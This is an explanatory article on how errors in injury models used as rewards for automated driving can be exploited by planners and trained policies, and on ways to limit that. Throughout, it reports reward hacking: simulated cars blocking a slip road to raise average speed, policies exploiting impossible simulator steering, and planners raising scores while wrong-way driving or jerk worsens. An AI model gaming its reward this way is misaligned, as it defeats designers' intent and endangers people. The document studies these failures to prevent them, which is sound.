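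The car also has to recognise the trait. A wheelchair or a small child is fairly easy to detect, but a camera can't reliably distinguish a frail 70-year-old from a fit one, and errors could leave some people with less protection than others. A designer can avoid this by setting the car's speed near pedestrians as if all of them were frail, and near motorcyclists as if none wore a helmet. The car then needs no personal information, and nobody gets less protection for being sturdy or wearing a helmet, but the car drives more slowly past everyone.

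## How a driving policy exploits errors in its injury model

A planner or training algorithm compares possible crashes and favours the ones with the lowest modelled harm. Some of these really are mild, but others look mild only because the model underestimates their harm, so the model's errors can determine which crash the car chooses. The same errors may have little effect on an insurer's forecast of how many serious injuries next year's crashes will cause, because many of the overestimates and underestimates cancel in the total.

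### Picking the lowest of ten estimates

Suppose a planner can choose between ten manoeuvres that would all do the same harm. The model's estimate for each manoeuvre is the true harm multiplied by e^(0.5z), where z is drawn separately each time from a standard normal distribution. About two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.65 of the truth, and each is as likely to be too high as too low.

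The planner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest estimate. If the errors are independent, the lowest of ten values of z is −1.54 on average, so the chosen manoeuvre typically appears to do less than half its real harm:

e^(0.5 × −1.54) = 0.46

The bias grows with the number of manoeuvres compared. The typical figure is 0.75 with two manoeuvres, 0.37 with 25 (the number that Wang and colleagues' emergency program compares) and 0.29 with 100. A more thorough search with the same model therefore makes the estimate for the chosen manoeuvre less accurate.

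Auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. It also cites auctions in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four made a profit. In decision-making, the problem is called the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

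In the ten-manoeuvre example the choice itself does no damage, because every option is equally harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies language models that improve themselves, gives a formula for options that differ. Applied to the logarithm of harm, with normally distributed errors, it becomes

overstatement = (1 − s) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, s is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is 1.54 for ten options. The real improvement over a typical option is s × σ × κ. If the true harms vary as much as the errors do, s is 0.5 and σ is 0.71. The chosen manoeuvre then appears to do 34% of the harm of a typical one but actually does 58%, so optimisation helps much less than the model predicts.

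Assuming independent errors is often too pessimistic. When the planner scores ten slightly different steering angles with the same injury curve, the estimates share most of the curve's errors, and a shared error doesn't change the ranking. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, selection alone makes the chosen manoeuvre look 71% as harmful as it is, compared with 46% if they are independent. The underestimate is likely to be larger when the planner compares different kinds of crash, such as hitting a pedestrian and hitting a car, because analysts fit those curves to separate data.

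A model can also mislead without any random error, as *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows with an example in which the outcome peaks at an intermediate level of treatment and is zero at the maximum. A model of the wrong shape can be accurate over the data as a whole and still recommend the maximum. If the peak is at or beyond the halfway point, the model predicts that the maximum will give at least three-quarters of the best possible outcome, when it actually gives zero. The paper attributes this to optimisation changing which cases occur. Injury models have the same weakness because their data come from human drivers, who rarely choose how they crash.

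### A near-tie between a pedestrian and a car

Porav and Newman's reward combines the German curve for pedestrian deaths with Joksch's rule for car occupants. Suppose that an automated car must hit either a pedestrian at 30 km/h or the front of another car, with a delta-v of 40 km/h and one occupant at risk. The two scores are

Pedestrian: 1 / (1 + exp(6.9 − 0.090 × 30)) = 0.0148

Occupant: (0.621 × 40 / 71)⁴ = 0.0150

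A planner that minimises this harm hits the pedestrian. If the slope of the pedestrian curve were 0.092 instead of 0.090, the pedestrian's risk would be 0.0157 and the planner would hit the car. Changing the constant from 6.9 to 6.88 also reverses the choice, so rounding alone could have this effect.

The steeper slope raises one estimated risk by 6% in a forecast, but it makes a planner move the collision from one person to another in every conflict like this one. A trained policy would probably be less consistent, because random variation in training can hide a difference of 0.0002. Two training runs with the same reward could therefore produce opposite choices.

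The two fatality curves give nearly equal risks, so if both were right, the wrong choice would add very little risk of death. The difference is larger for serious injuries, which these curves leave out. The pedestrian's risk of serious injury is about 11% on the German curve, roughly twice the risk of about 5% for occupants on Wang's curve.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, the corresponding failure is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the written reward but badly on what the designers want. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) locates this failure where the proxy reward far exceeds the true reward. For an injury penalty, that is where the model greatly underestimates harm. Knox and colleagues object that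 the term "reward hacking" unfairly blames the policy for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues that shows how hard it is to rule out reward hacking. Two reward functions are "hackable" if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a set of policies that includes every small adjustment to at least one of its members. Under these assumptions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Except in the equal-score case, errors in an injury model that change the ranking at all will reverse the order of at least one pair of policies.

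This theorem doesn't cover a planner that picks from a fixed list. For finite lists, Skalse and colleagues proved that an imperfect but unhackable proxy exists, apart from a degenerate case that the 2026 paper corrects. A particular injury model may still be hackable, and the near-tie shows that two options are enough for a reversal.

The theorem also doesn't establish how much damage follows, or, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, whether a policy trained on a hackable proxy does good or harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more practical definition of hacking. It starts from a base policy, which for cars could be ordinary human driving, and calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy meets. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that scores worse on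 the true reward than the base policy does. By this definition, an injury model that fits human crashes well is a reasonable proxy, but its fit doesn't show what happens after optimisation.

How badly things go depends partly on how often the model makes enormous errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that rare, extreme errors can make heavy optimisation useless or even harmful. Their proof assumed that the errors were independent of the true goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ the error, and study G as optimisation pushes M above an ever higher threshold m. If G and ξ are jointly normal with mean zero, and G has the larger variance, then G keeps improving:

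average G ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

Here a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If the error is independent of the goal and has a quarter of its variance, 80% of the gain in the proxy is a gain in the goal. In the other case, the goal has an exponential distribution, while the error is occasionally huge and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Optimising the proxy then drives the goal towards zero, its worst possible value.

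These limits are for quantities with no upper bound, and an injury probability can't exceed 1, so the results apply to driving only by analogy. The analogy is most useful for harms that the model leaves out. A fitted curve is usually wrong by a modest factor, but an omitted harm scores zero however severe it is. If a planner compares 1,000 dangerous manoeuvres, and the model is exactly right about 999 of them but rates the other as harmless, the planner will pick that one every time.

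### Experiments from 2022 to 2026

In an early systematic experiment, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained simulated automated cars to help human-driven traffic flow where a slip road joins a highway. The true goal was mainly a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Policies with small neural networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the automated car on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the car on the slip road never finished its trip.

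Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. Optimising five of these rewards reduced the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden as the networks grew. This reward hacking occurred even though most of the flawed rewards correlated strongly with the true reward. The networks were small by present standards, and greater capability didn't always lead to hacking. In one video game, more capable policies also did better on the true goal.

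In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined planners that other researchers had optimised on driving scores. One widely used score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress, time to collision and comfort, but gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. The team built 42 pairs of trajectories matched on the other scored criteria. In each pair, one trajectory went the wrong way, for 8.8 m on average. The average difference in score within a pair was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

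Optimising a planner for a score can worsen behaviour that the score omits. Reinforcement learning raised the score of one model, ReCogDrive-2B, from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction, which the score ignores, fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another model, NoRD, improved on both measures, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that it had more room to improve.

They also found problems with pass-or-fail terms. Training a planner called Plan-R1 raised its peak jerk, the maximum rate at which acceleration changes, by 0.14 to 0.21 m/s³, while its comfort score changed by less than 0.01. A MAIS3+ threshold is also a pass-or-fail term.

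### Six kinds of error and what they reward

The table lists errors that could affect an injury-based reward. "Observed" means researchers have seen the resulting behaviour in a policy or planner, and "inferred" means the behaviour follows from the arithmetic of the reward.

| Error | Driving it rewards | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only deaths | Accepting slow contact with people to remove a small chance of a fast impact | Inferred |
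| Extending a curve to angles without data | Turning so that contact happens at an angle the curve underrates | Inferred |
| Counting the same harm twice | Avoiding that harm at the expense of others | Inferred |
| Stopping at the first impact | Moving off, or into a second collision, after the first | Inferred |
| Simulating impossible motion | Manoeuvres that fail on a real vehicle | Observed in simulation and on small-scale cars |
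| Leaving people out | Shifting risk onto them | Observed in simulation |

A death-risk curve gives slow impacts very little weight. Suppose braking is certain to end in hitting a pedestrian at 20 km/h, while swerving has a 5% chance of hitting one at 60 km/h. On the German death curve, braking causes 0.006 expected deaths and swerving 0.009, so braking looks better. On the German serious-injury curve, braking causes 0.058 expected serious injuries and swerving 0.027, so swerving looks better. Biased crash samples can cause the opposite error by making slow impacts look too dangerous.

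A policy can exploit unusual impact angles because the injury formula returns a risk for them even when no data support it. Suppose a designer took Waymo's rule for cyclists and motorcyclists, which treats a contact away from the vehicle's front as a frontal one at 30% lower speed, and applied it to pedestrians with the German death curve. A car at 45 km/h could then cut the modelled risk from 5.5% to 1.7% by turning at the last moment so that its side hits the pedestrian. If the rule doesn't hold for pedestrians, training reinforces the turn even though it doesn't help the person hit.

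Counting the same collision more than once in the reward can undo the benefit of an injury curve. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for a short time to collision and bonuses for every collision-free step among the terms designers use. Both are forms of reward shaping that overlap with a collision penalty. In the one-second conflict, braking has a 90% chance of contact and swerving has a 20% chance. At 500 points per serious injury, the expected penalty is 9 points for braking and 25 for swerving, so the car brakes. If overlapping terms add 30 points to any contact, the penalties become 36 for braking and 31 for swerving, and the car swerves.

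Counting repair costs twice, an error that Knox and colleagues warn about, could also change which collision the policy prefers when the two cost nearly the same. With the pedestrian slope at 0.092 and $11.6 million per death, hitting the car costs about $8,000 less than hitting the pedestrian before repairs. A $5,000 repair bill for the car collision reduces that difference to about $3,000. If the reward counts the bill twice, once as a collision cost and again as a running cost, hitting the pedestrian becomes about $2,000 cheaper.

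### Harm after the first impact

An injury model that considers only the first impact omits harm that follows, as in a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Fortune (2024) reported that the robotaxi hit her and stopped, but classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with her pinned beneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), at 7.7 mph according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. She survived with severe injuries, which Teoh and colleagues say the dragging likely made worse.

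Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical cause of the crash, identified errors in detecting the pedestrian's position, the car's own position, and which part of the car had hit her. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the software lost track of her and that the car could have waited for a remote worker's confirmation before moving. These findings concern perception, location and operating procedure, so they are not evidence that a reward function caused the crash.

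An injury model based on the first impact would take the robotaxi's speed when it hit the pedestrian, and perhaps her age, and return one probability. It would leave out her injuries from the other car and from the dragging. Entering the dragging speed of 7.7 mph (12.4 km/h) wouldn't help. The German death curve gives a risk of 0.3% at that speed, but Rosén and Sander fitted it to data that excluded people who were already lying on the road.

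Some simulators make this omission hard to fix. In GPUDrive, the simulator used in *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), vehicles disappear when they collide, so the penalty applies only at that moment. Training then includes nothing that happens after a collision and gives the policy no incentive to stay still. If the simulation continued but penalised only the first contact, moving off could earn points for progress without further penalty. Pulling over is normally a safety measure, as *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes, so a designer might even reward it. The reward would need a separate term for harm to anyone under or against the car.

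### Flaws in the simulator

A policy can also score well because the simulator allows something a real car can't do. Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an emergency policy by racing simulated cars, then tested it on a one-tenth-scale car. Their simulator lets the steering jump from full left to full right in a single time step. They report that policies that exploit this swerve from side to side on real hardware, so they subtract 2 points for each full reversal. As written, the penalty applies only when the product of the two steering commands is exactly −1, so a swing from full left to 99% right is not penalised.

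The car in the one-second conflict can move about 1.6 m sideways before it reaches the pedestrian. If this kind of flaw gave the simulated car twice the real tyre grip, it could move about 3.2 m, and the policy could learn to swerve around people whom a real car would hit. The injury model would not reveal the error, because the simulated car does not hit anyone.

Zhu and colleagues found that a change in how the simulator carries out a plan can reverse the benefit of training. In one version, a controller steers a simple model of a car along the planned path. In the other, called playback, the car moves exactly as planned. They tested a planner called Qwen-Drive in 288 difficult scenes, before and after reinforcement learning:

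| How the simulator carries out the plan | Score before and after | Road departures before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and car model | 0.697, 0.834 | 66, 27 |
| Playback | 0.787, 0.398 | 26, 111 |

Both sizes of ReCogDrive showed the same reversal, while NoRD and another planner improved under both methods. The reversal shows that the measured gains depended on the simulator. Because playback is the less realistic of the two methods, the reversal doesn't show that the trained planners would fail on a road.

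*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart to the 2022 theorem for errors in a simulator's predictions of the next situation. When the set of policies is large enough, two simulators that rank policies differently will almost always put some pair of policies in opposite orders. The conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward for a finite list of policies do not guarantee an unexploitable simulator.

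### Omitted people and the DriveVLM-RL results

Geisslinger's selfish planner, which counted only its own occupants, caused more than twice as much modelled harm to vulnerable road users as the planner that counted everyone. A reward can also count every collision but ignore who is involved. The collision penalty in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) rises with speed but is the same whether the vehicle hits a van or a child.

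In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on vision-language models, which relate images to text. Their earlier reward, VLM-RL, gives a scene a low score if it resembles a description of two cars colliding. Their new reward, DriveVLM-RL, also generates descriptions of dangers involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The comparison also included ChatScene-PPO, a policy that learned from a reward for smooth driving.

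One experiment removed all collision penalties and let training continue after the car hit a vulnerable road user. VLM-RL had the lowest rate of collisions with vehicles but the most collisions with vulnerable road users, averaging 608 during training, compared with 556 for ChatScene-PPO and 476 for DriveVLM-RL. VLM-RL's reward mentions only cars and would be expected to produce this pattern, but DriveVLM-RL's count had a standard deviation of 176 across three training runs, which is larger than the gap of 132 between it and VLM-RL.

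The team then tested the three policies on ten routes in the CARLA simulator:

| Policy | Collisions per trial | Average collision speed | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 0.13 | 4.59 km/h | 40% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.20 | 0.69 km/h | 50% |
| ChatScene-PPO | 0.53 | 3.91 km/h | 47% |

VLM-RL had the fewest collisions, but they happened at the highest speeds. DriveVLM-RL collided about 50% more often, at less than a sixth of VLM-RL's collision speed. In the main experiment, which kept the collision penalty, VLM-RL again collided less often than DriveVLM-RL (0.10 times per trial, against 0.20) but at a higher speed (10.09 km/h, against 1.75 km/h).

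Ten routes and three training runs make only 30 trials, so the first two rows of the table correspond to about four and six collisions. VLM-RL's collision speed had a standard deviation of 4.09 km/h between runs. The spread in DriveVLM-RL's collision rate implies that one of its runs had no collisions. If that run was counted as 0 km/h in the average collision speed, the other two averaged about 1 km/h, still well below VLM-RL's figure.

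Counting collisions alone can also favour a car that hardly moves. In the main experiment, a policy called VLM-RM had no collisions in testing, but it travelled only 3.6 m per trial and never reached a destination. Another policy, trained with a penalty of 1 for a collision and no other reward, averaged 0.45 km/h.

Huang and colleagues treat DriveVLM-RL's lower collision speed as a safety advantage, but whether it would mean fewer injuries depends on the injury model. The following comparisons assume that every collision in the table involved a pedestrian and happened at the average speed. If harm is measured as collision rate times squared speed, VLM-RL is about 29 times as harmful as DriveVLM-RL. The German serious-injury curve instead gives 0.25 expected injuries per 100 trials for VLM-RL and 0.29 for DriveVLM-RL, so VLM-RL looks slightly safer. The ranking reverses because the collisions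 are slow and the curve overstates risk near zero speed.

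## Limiting the harm a wrong injury model can do

Every injury model has errors, so a designer also has to limit what those errors can make the car do. One approach makes the reward more cautious where the model is uncertain. Others make most decisions without the model, keep the policy close to driving that people already trust, or let a second controller overrule the policy. Researchers have tested most of these methods on other tasks, but not with an injury model in the reward.

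### Using several injury curves

An ensemble is a set of models that estimate the same quantity. To build one for injury risk, a designer can collect published curves, refit them to resampled crashes and vary the assumptions about missing cases. The training program then calculates the harm H of each simulated collision on all K curves. Instead of the mean, it penalises an upper bound, which can be the highest estimate or the mean plus λ standard deviations:

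H_upper = max(H₁, …, H_K)

H_upper = mean(H) + λ × SD(H)

Suppose a robotaxi has an unusual front, and its designer can't tell which of three earlier curves for serious pedestrian injury fits it best. Braking leaves a 90% chance of hitting a pedestrian at 15 km/h, and swerving leaves a 7% chance of hitting them at 45 km/h. The table gives the approximate number of serious injuries per 100 such conflicts.

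| Manoeuvre | German curve | US curve, average vehicle | US curve, pickup | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Swerve | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

The mean favours swerving and the highest estimate favours braking. The second formula also favours braking if λ is above about 0.7. Braking, the cautious choice, causes 1.8 more injuries per 100 conflicts than swerving if the German curve is right and 1.3 more if the average US curve is right, but 1.8 fewer if the pickup curve is right.

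Using an upper bound on injury risk also favours people whose injuries researchers have studied least. Credible risk curves for children would probably disagree widely, which would raise the upper bound on their estimated risk. A car that had to hit either a child or an adult would then tend to hit the adult because data on children are scarce, without anyone having decided whose injury matters more.

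Ensembles can't reveal errors that all their members share. In the earlier example of ten equally harmful manoeuvres, the chosen one's estimated harm was 46% of its real harm. Averaging the logarithms of four models' estimates raises that figure to 68% if the models' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because analysts fitted all four models to similar crashes, the figure rises only to 49%.

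In an early driving test of this idea, *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) trained a simulated racing car with an ensemble of ten value functions, which estimate future reward. When the car chose actions in training, it subtracted 0.1 times the variance of the ten estimates from each action's estimated value. A second policy, the adversary, sometimes took control and tried to make the car crash. In tests against an adversary, the average penalty for crashing or getting stuck was 1.0 points per drive without the variance terms and 0.1 with them. When random disturbances replaced the adversary in training, the car's variance term barely helped in the same test (2.0 points, against 2.1 without it). All ten value functions were trained on the same reward, so the variance could be zero for a collision whose injury penalty was far too low.

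In BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues account for uncertainty in how often sensors fail. When a sensor misses n_f of n pedestrians, they estimate its failure probability as (n_f + 1) / (n + 2), so a sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters still gets a probability of about 0.001. In their example with three sensors, this gives 1.1 missed pedestrians in 100,000, while the raw failure rates would give 0.2. They note that engineers can often take injury-curve coefficients from the literature without estimating them again, but a designer could treat those coefficients as uncertain too.

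### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. To calculate it, the training program or planner samples many outcomes of a manoeuvre, sorts them by harm and averages the worst share.

In the same conflict, the German curve gives a serious-injury risk of 4.1% for an impact at 15 km/h and 27% for one at 45 km/h. The worst tenth of braking outcomes are all impacts at 15 km/h, so their average risk is 4.1%. Of the worst tenth of swerving outcomes, 70% are impacts at 45 km/h and the rest are misses, so their average risk is 19%. CVaR therefore favours braking, although the mean risk on this curve favours swerving.

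This result depends on what counts as an outcome. If the simulator instead randomly samples whether each collision injures the pedestrian, the worst tenth of outcomes contains every injury, and CVaR ranks the manoeuvres as the mean does. A designer therefore has to state whether CVaR applies to the modelled risk or to simulated injuries.

CVaR also makes training noisier. An average over the worst tenth of outcomes uses a tenth of the samples, so its random error is roughly three times as large for the same spread. CVaR does not correct a wrong injury curve either. If the curve assigns no injury risk to side contacts, even the worst tenth of them will be scored as harmless.

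Designers can combine the two ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates CVaR separately for each member of an ensemble and uses the variance between members to measure missing knowledge. It aggregates the variance over all available actions, so the result can flag an unfamiliar situation but can't show which manoeuvre is uncertain.

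### Limits in place of weights

Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on harm instead of a price. The policy maximises its expected return J while keeping its expected cost D, such as the number of collisions, at or below a limit η. A common method adds a multiplier λ and solves

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J − λ(D − η)

Training alternates between improving the policy with the current λ and adjusting λ, raising it if D is above the limit and lowering it if D is below. The designer no longer has to guess how many points to deduct for a collision, because training adjusts λ until the policy meets the limit.

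Errors in the injury model affect the constraint if D is modelled harm, but not if D counts contacts. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the harm formula from Geisslinger's planner as the cost, and report lower ethical risk than their baselines in simulations based on recorded US traffic. But if that formula gave half the true harm, a policy at the limit would cause twice the harm its designers had accepted. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constraints replace the difficulty of writing a good reward with that of writing good limits.

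Training with a constraint also requires examples of the rare events the constraint is meant to control. Li and Okhrin found that the cost was close to zero almost all the time, with occasional spikes, so their program more often replays the experiences it predicted least accurately. Because D is an average over many drives, a policy can meet the limit and choose badly in an unusual emergency.

### Ranking objectives

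*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) defines a lexicographic objective as one that ranks goals strictly, so that even an infinitesimal gain in the first goal outweighs a large gain in the second. If avoiding contact ranks above reducing severity, the injury model affects only the choice between actions that are equally good at avoiding contact.

If applied literally, this rule has the same fault as the fixed collision penalty. In the one-second conflict, the vehicle swerves, which makes contact less likely but almost triples the expected harm to the pedestrian.

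One remedy is to use the ranking only while the car can still avoid contact. If any manoeuvres have a collision probability below, say, one in 10,000, the planner chooses among them without using the injury model. If none do, it minimises expected harm. A wrong injury curve can then affect only conflicts that are already serious, though the method still relies on the estimated collision probabilities.

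Strict ranking has another practical problem, which Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a different paper with the same main title, tried to solve. Estimates of future reward are noisy, and a strict ranking may give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance, so the car may never move. Their method ranks safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, and treats small differences as ties:

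1. For each objective, a network estimates the distribution of future rewards for every action.
2. The program measures how far each action falls short of the best one at each point in the distribution, and averages the shortfalls.
3. Actions whose averages differ by no more than a tolerance ε count as tied. Clearly worse actions drop out.
4. The next objective decides among the actions that remain.

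The team tested the method at simulated junctions without traffic lights. The table gives the share of trips that ended in a collision.

| Traffic density | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, ensemble | Ranked objectives | Ranked objectives, compared by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 27.2% | 17.5% | 44.8% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% | 45.1% | 31.4% | 69.2% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% | 48.5% | 35.3% | 73.8% |

Ranking the objectives reduced collisions by about a third compared with a weighted sum, but the car still crashed on more than a third of trips in the densest traffic. The ensemble had mixed results, but it was used only to test whether a larger network helps, with no penalty for disagreement among its members.

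The CVaR version did worst. Its looser tolerance explains part of the gap, but comparing whole distributions at the same tolerance gave collision rates of 21.7%, 40.3% and 51.2%. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute the difference to the information lost when CVaR reduces a distribution to one number. The experiment used CVaR to compare actions under ranked objectives, so it is weak evidence of how CVaR would perform in an injury penalty.

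### Speed caps and safe distances

A designer can also prevent many conflicts with rules that contain no injury probability. Where a parked van or a bend could hide someone, the car can keep to a speed from which it could stop within the distance d that it can see:

v_max = a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

Here a is the braking deceleration and t is the delay before the brakes act. With d = 8 m, t = 0.5 s and a = 8 m/s², the cap is 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. On a wet road with a = 5 m/s², it falls to 24 km/h. Driving at 29 instead of 50 km/h adds about 5 seconds per 100 m. The cap fails if the car overestimates how far it can see or how well its tires grip, or if someone steps out less than d ahead of it.

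Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules that Mobileye developed, applies similar reasoning to the gap between vehicles. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it plausibly can, and that the car behind speeds up throughout its response time ρ before braking gently. The minimum gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if that is negative. The rear and front cars travel at v_r and v_f, a_max is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b_min is the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and b_max is the front car's hardest braking. For two cars at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_max = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap is 23 m. Setting b_min to 8 m/s² cuts it to 9 m, so the assumptions about braking matter a great deal.

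These rules work best as hard limits. In 2025, Abouelazm and colleagues instead used RSS as a penalty that is highest where two vehicles would touch and fades with distance. The penalty gives the policy a useful signal before a crash, but other terms in the reward can still outweigh it. Neither a hard limit nor a penalty of this kind helps the car choose between crashes once contact is unavoidable.

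### When caution causes crashes

Hard braking protects people in front but endangers those behind. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, and a driver 10 m behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the car also brakes at 8 m/s², the driver hits it at about 28 km/h. If it brakes at 5 m/s², the driver stops with about 3 m to spare.

In Wang and colleagues' three-vehicle braking simulation, average harm rose as the starting gaps grew when the middle vehicle braked as hard as it could. The middle vehicle could brake at 7 m/s² and the last one at only 6 m/s², so a longer gap gave their speeds more time to diverge before impact. These results come from simulations of very close following, and the harm on real roads would depend on how human drivers react.

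Caution can also cause harm before any emergency. In Geisslinger's simulations, lowering the maximum acceptable risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million slightly increased total harm. When testing a cap or an upper bound, a designer should therefore include the people behind the car and count unnecessary braking as well as missed hazards.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

An injury model is most reliable for the kinds of crash in its data, which come from human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024 to penalise a policy for visiting situations that a trusted base policy rarely visits. Training maximises

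J(π, proxy) − λ√χ²

where J is the policy's average reward under the proxy and χ² measures how much its driving differs from the base policy's. To calculate χ², find the share of time that each policy spends in each combination of situation and action. Square the new policy's share, divide it by the base policy's share, add up the results and subtract 1. In practice, a second neural network estimates these ratios by learning to tell the two policies' driving apart.

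The penalty comes from a theorem. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

with each gain measured in standard deviations of its reward under the base policy. For r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the formula guarantees a real improvement only if χ² is below about 5.3. The theorem also requires that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does.

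Suppose that human drivers turn side-on to a pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 emergencies, and that a trained policy does so in 1 of 10 because the injury model underrates the harm from side contact. Over emergencies alone, χ² is 9.8, so the guarantee no longer holds. But if emergencies make up one step in a million and the policies otherwise drive alike, χ² over all driving is only about 0.00001. To restrain the policy's choice of crash, a designer therefore has to compare the policies within emergencies, where data on human driving are scarce.

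Penalising only the differences between a car's actions and a human driver's can miss small changes that cause serious harm. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a car that always brakes a fraction of a second later than a human driver would acts almost the same way but may hit people at a much higher speed.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on the traffic task in which Pan and colleagues had found cars blocking a slip road. The true reward was the negative of total commute time:

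| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy, modelled on human driving | −2,280 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, no penalty | −57,380 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, with the penalty | −1,150 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 |

The penalty prevented the failure and achieved most of the possible improvement. However, the researchers tested several penalty strengths and used the true reward to identify the best one, which produced this result. A designer who has only an injury model can't select the strength this way. The method can also preserve human faults, since it discourages emergency manoeuvres that are better than anything human drivers attempt.

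### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design starts from the fact that designers write a reward with certain scenes in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. For each candidate set of weights w, they calculate

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(w)) / Z(w)

V(w) is the score under w of the driving that the written reward produces in the design scenes, β reflects how skilled the designer is, and Z(w) corrects for candidate rewards that give every behaviour a high score. The car samples several candidates from this distribution and picks the trajectory whose lowest score across those candidates is highest.

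Suppose a designer tests a reward only in scenes with adults. The car will drive the same way in those scenes whether the reward counts a child's injury the same as an adult's or five times as much. The method therefore treats both rewards as possible, and planning for the worst case makes the car keep further from children.

In the 2017 experiment, a simulated robot crossed a grid to reach a target. The designer's map had only dirt and grass, but 5% of the test map was lava. Robots using the method entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that sorted the ground into the known categories. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, so the literal robots headed for it. Robots using the method had to infer the intended reward from the classifier's output, which made it harder to work out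 what was uncertain. A car whose perception system has no category for a person lying on the road would have a similar problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. The result also depends on the reference behaviour used to compare scores. If the reference is the starting position, an uncertain robot tends to stay where it is, which is harmless on a grid but not in a motorway lane. Later work, including *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes several ways to calculate the cautious policy, such as taking the worst case for each situation or for the whole trajectory. The method is also hard to scale up, because the original version must repeatedly solve a planning problem and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

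### Fallback controllers

A fallback controller takes over when the main policy's plan looks dangerous. The hybrid in the three-vehicle braking study uses constant deceleration whenever that has the lower predicted harm. When Wang and colleagues tested it with the policy whose training had stopped too early, the hybrid's average harm was 7.4, compared with 12.2 for the policy alone and 9.9 for constant deceleration alone. The fallback protected against a badly trained policy, and the hybrid did less harm on average than either controller alone because each was better in some scenarios.

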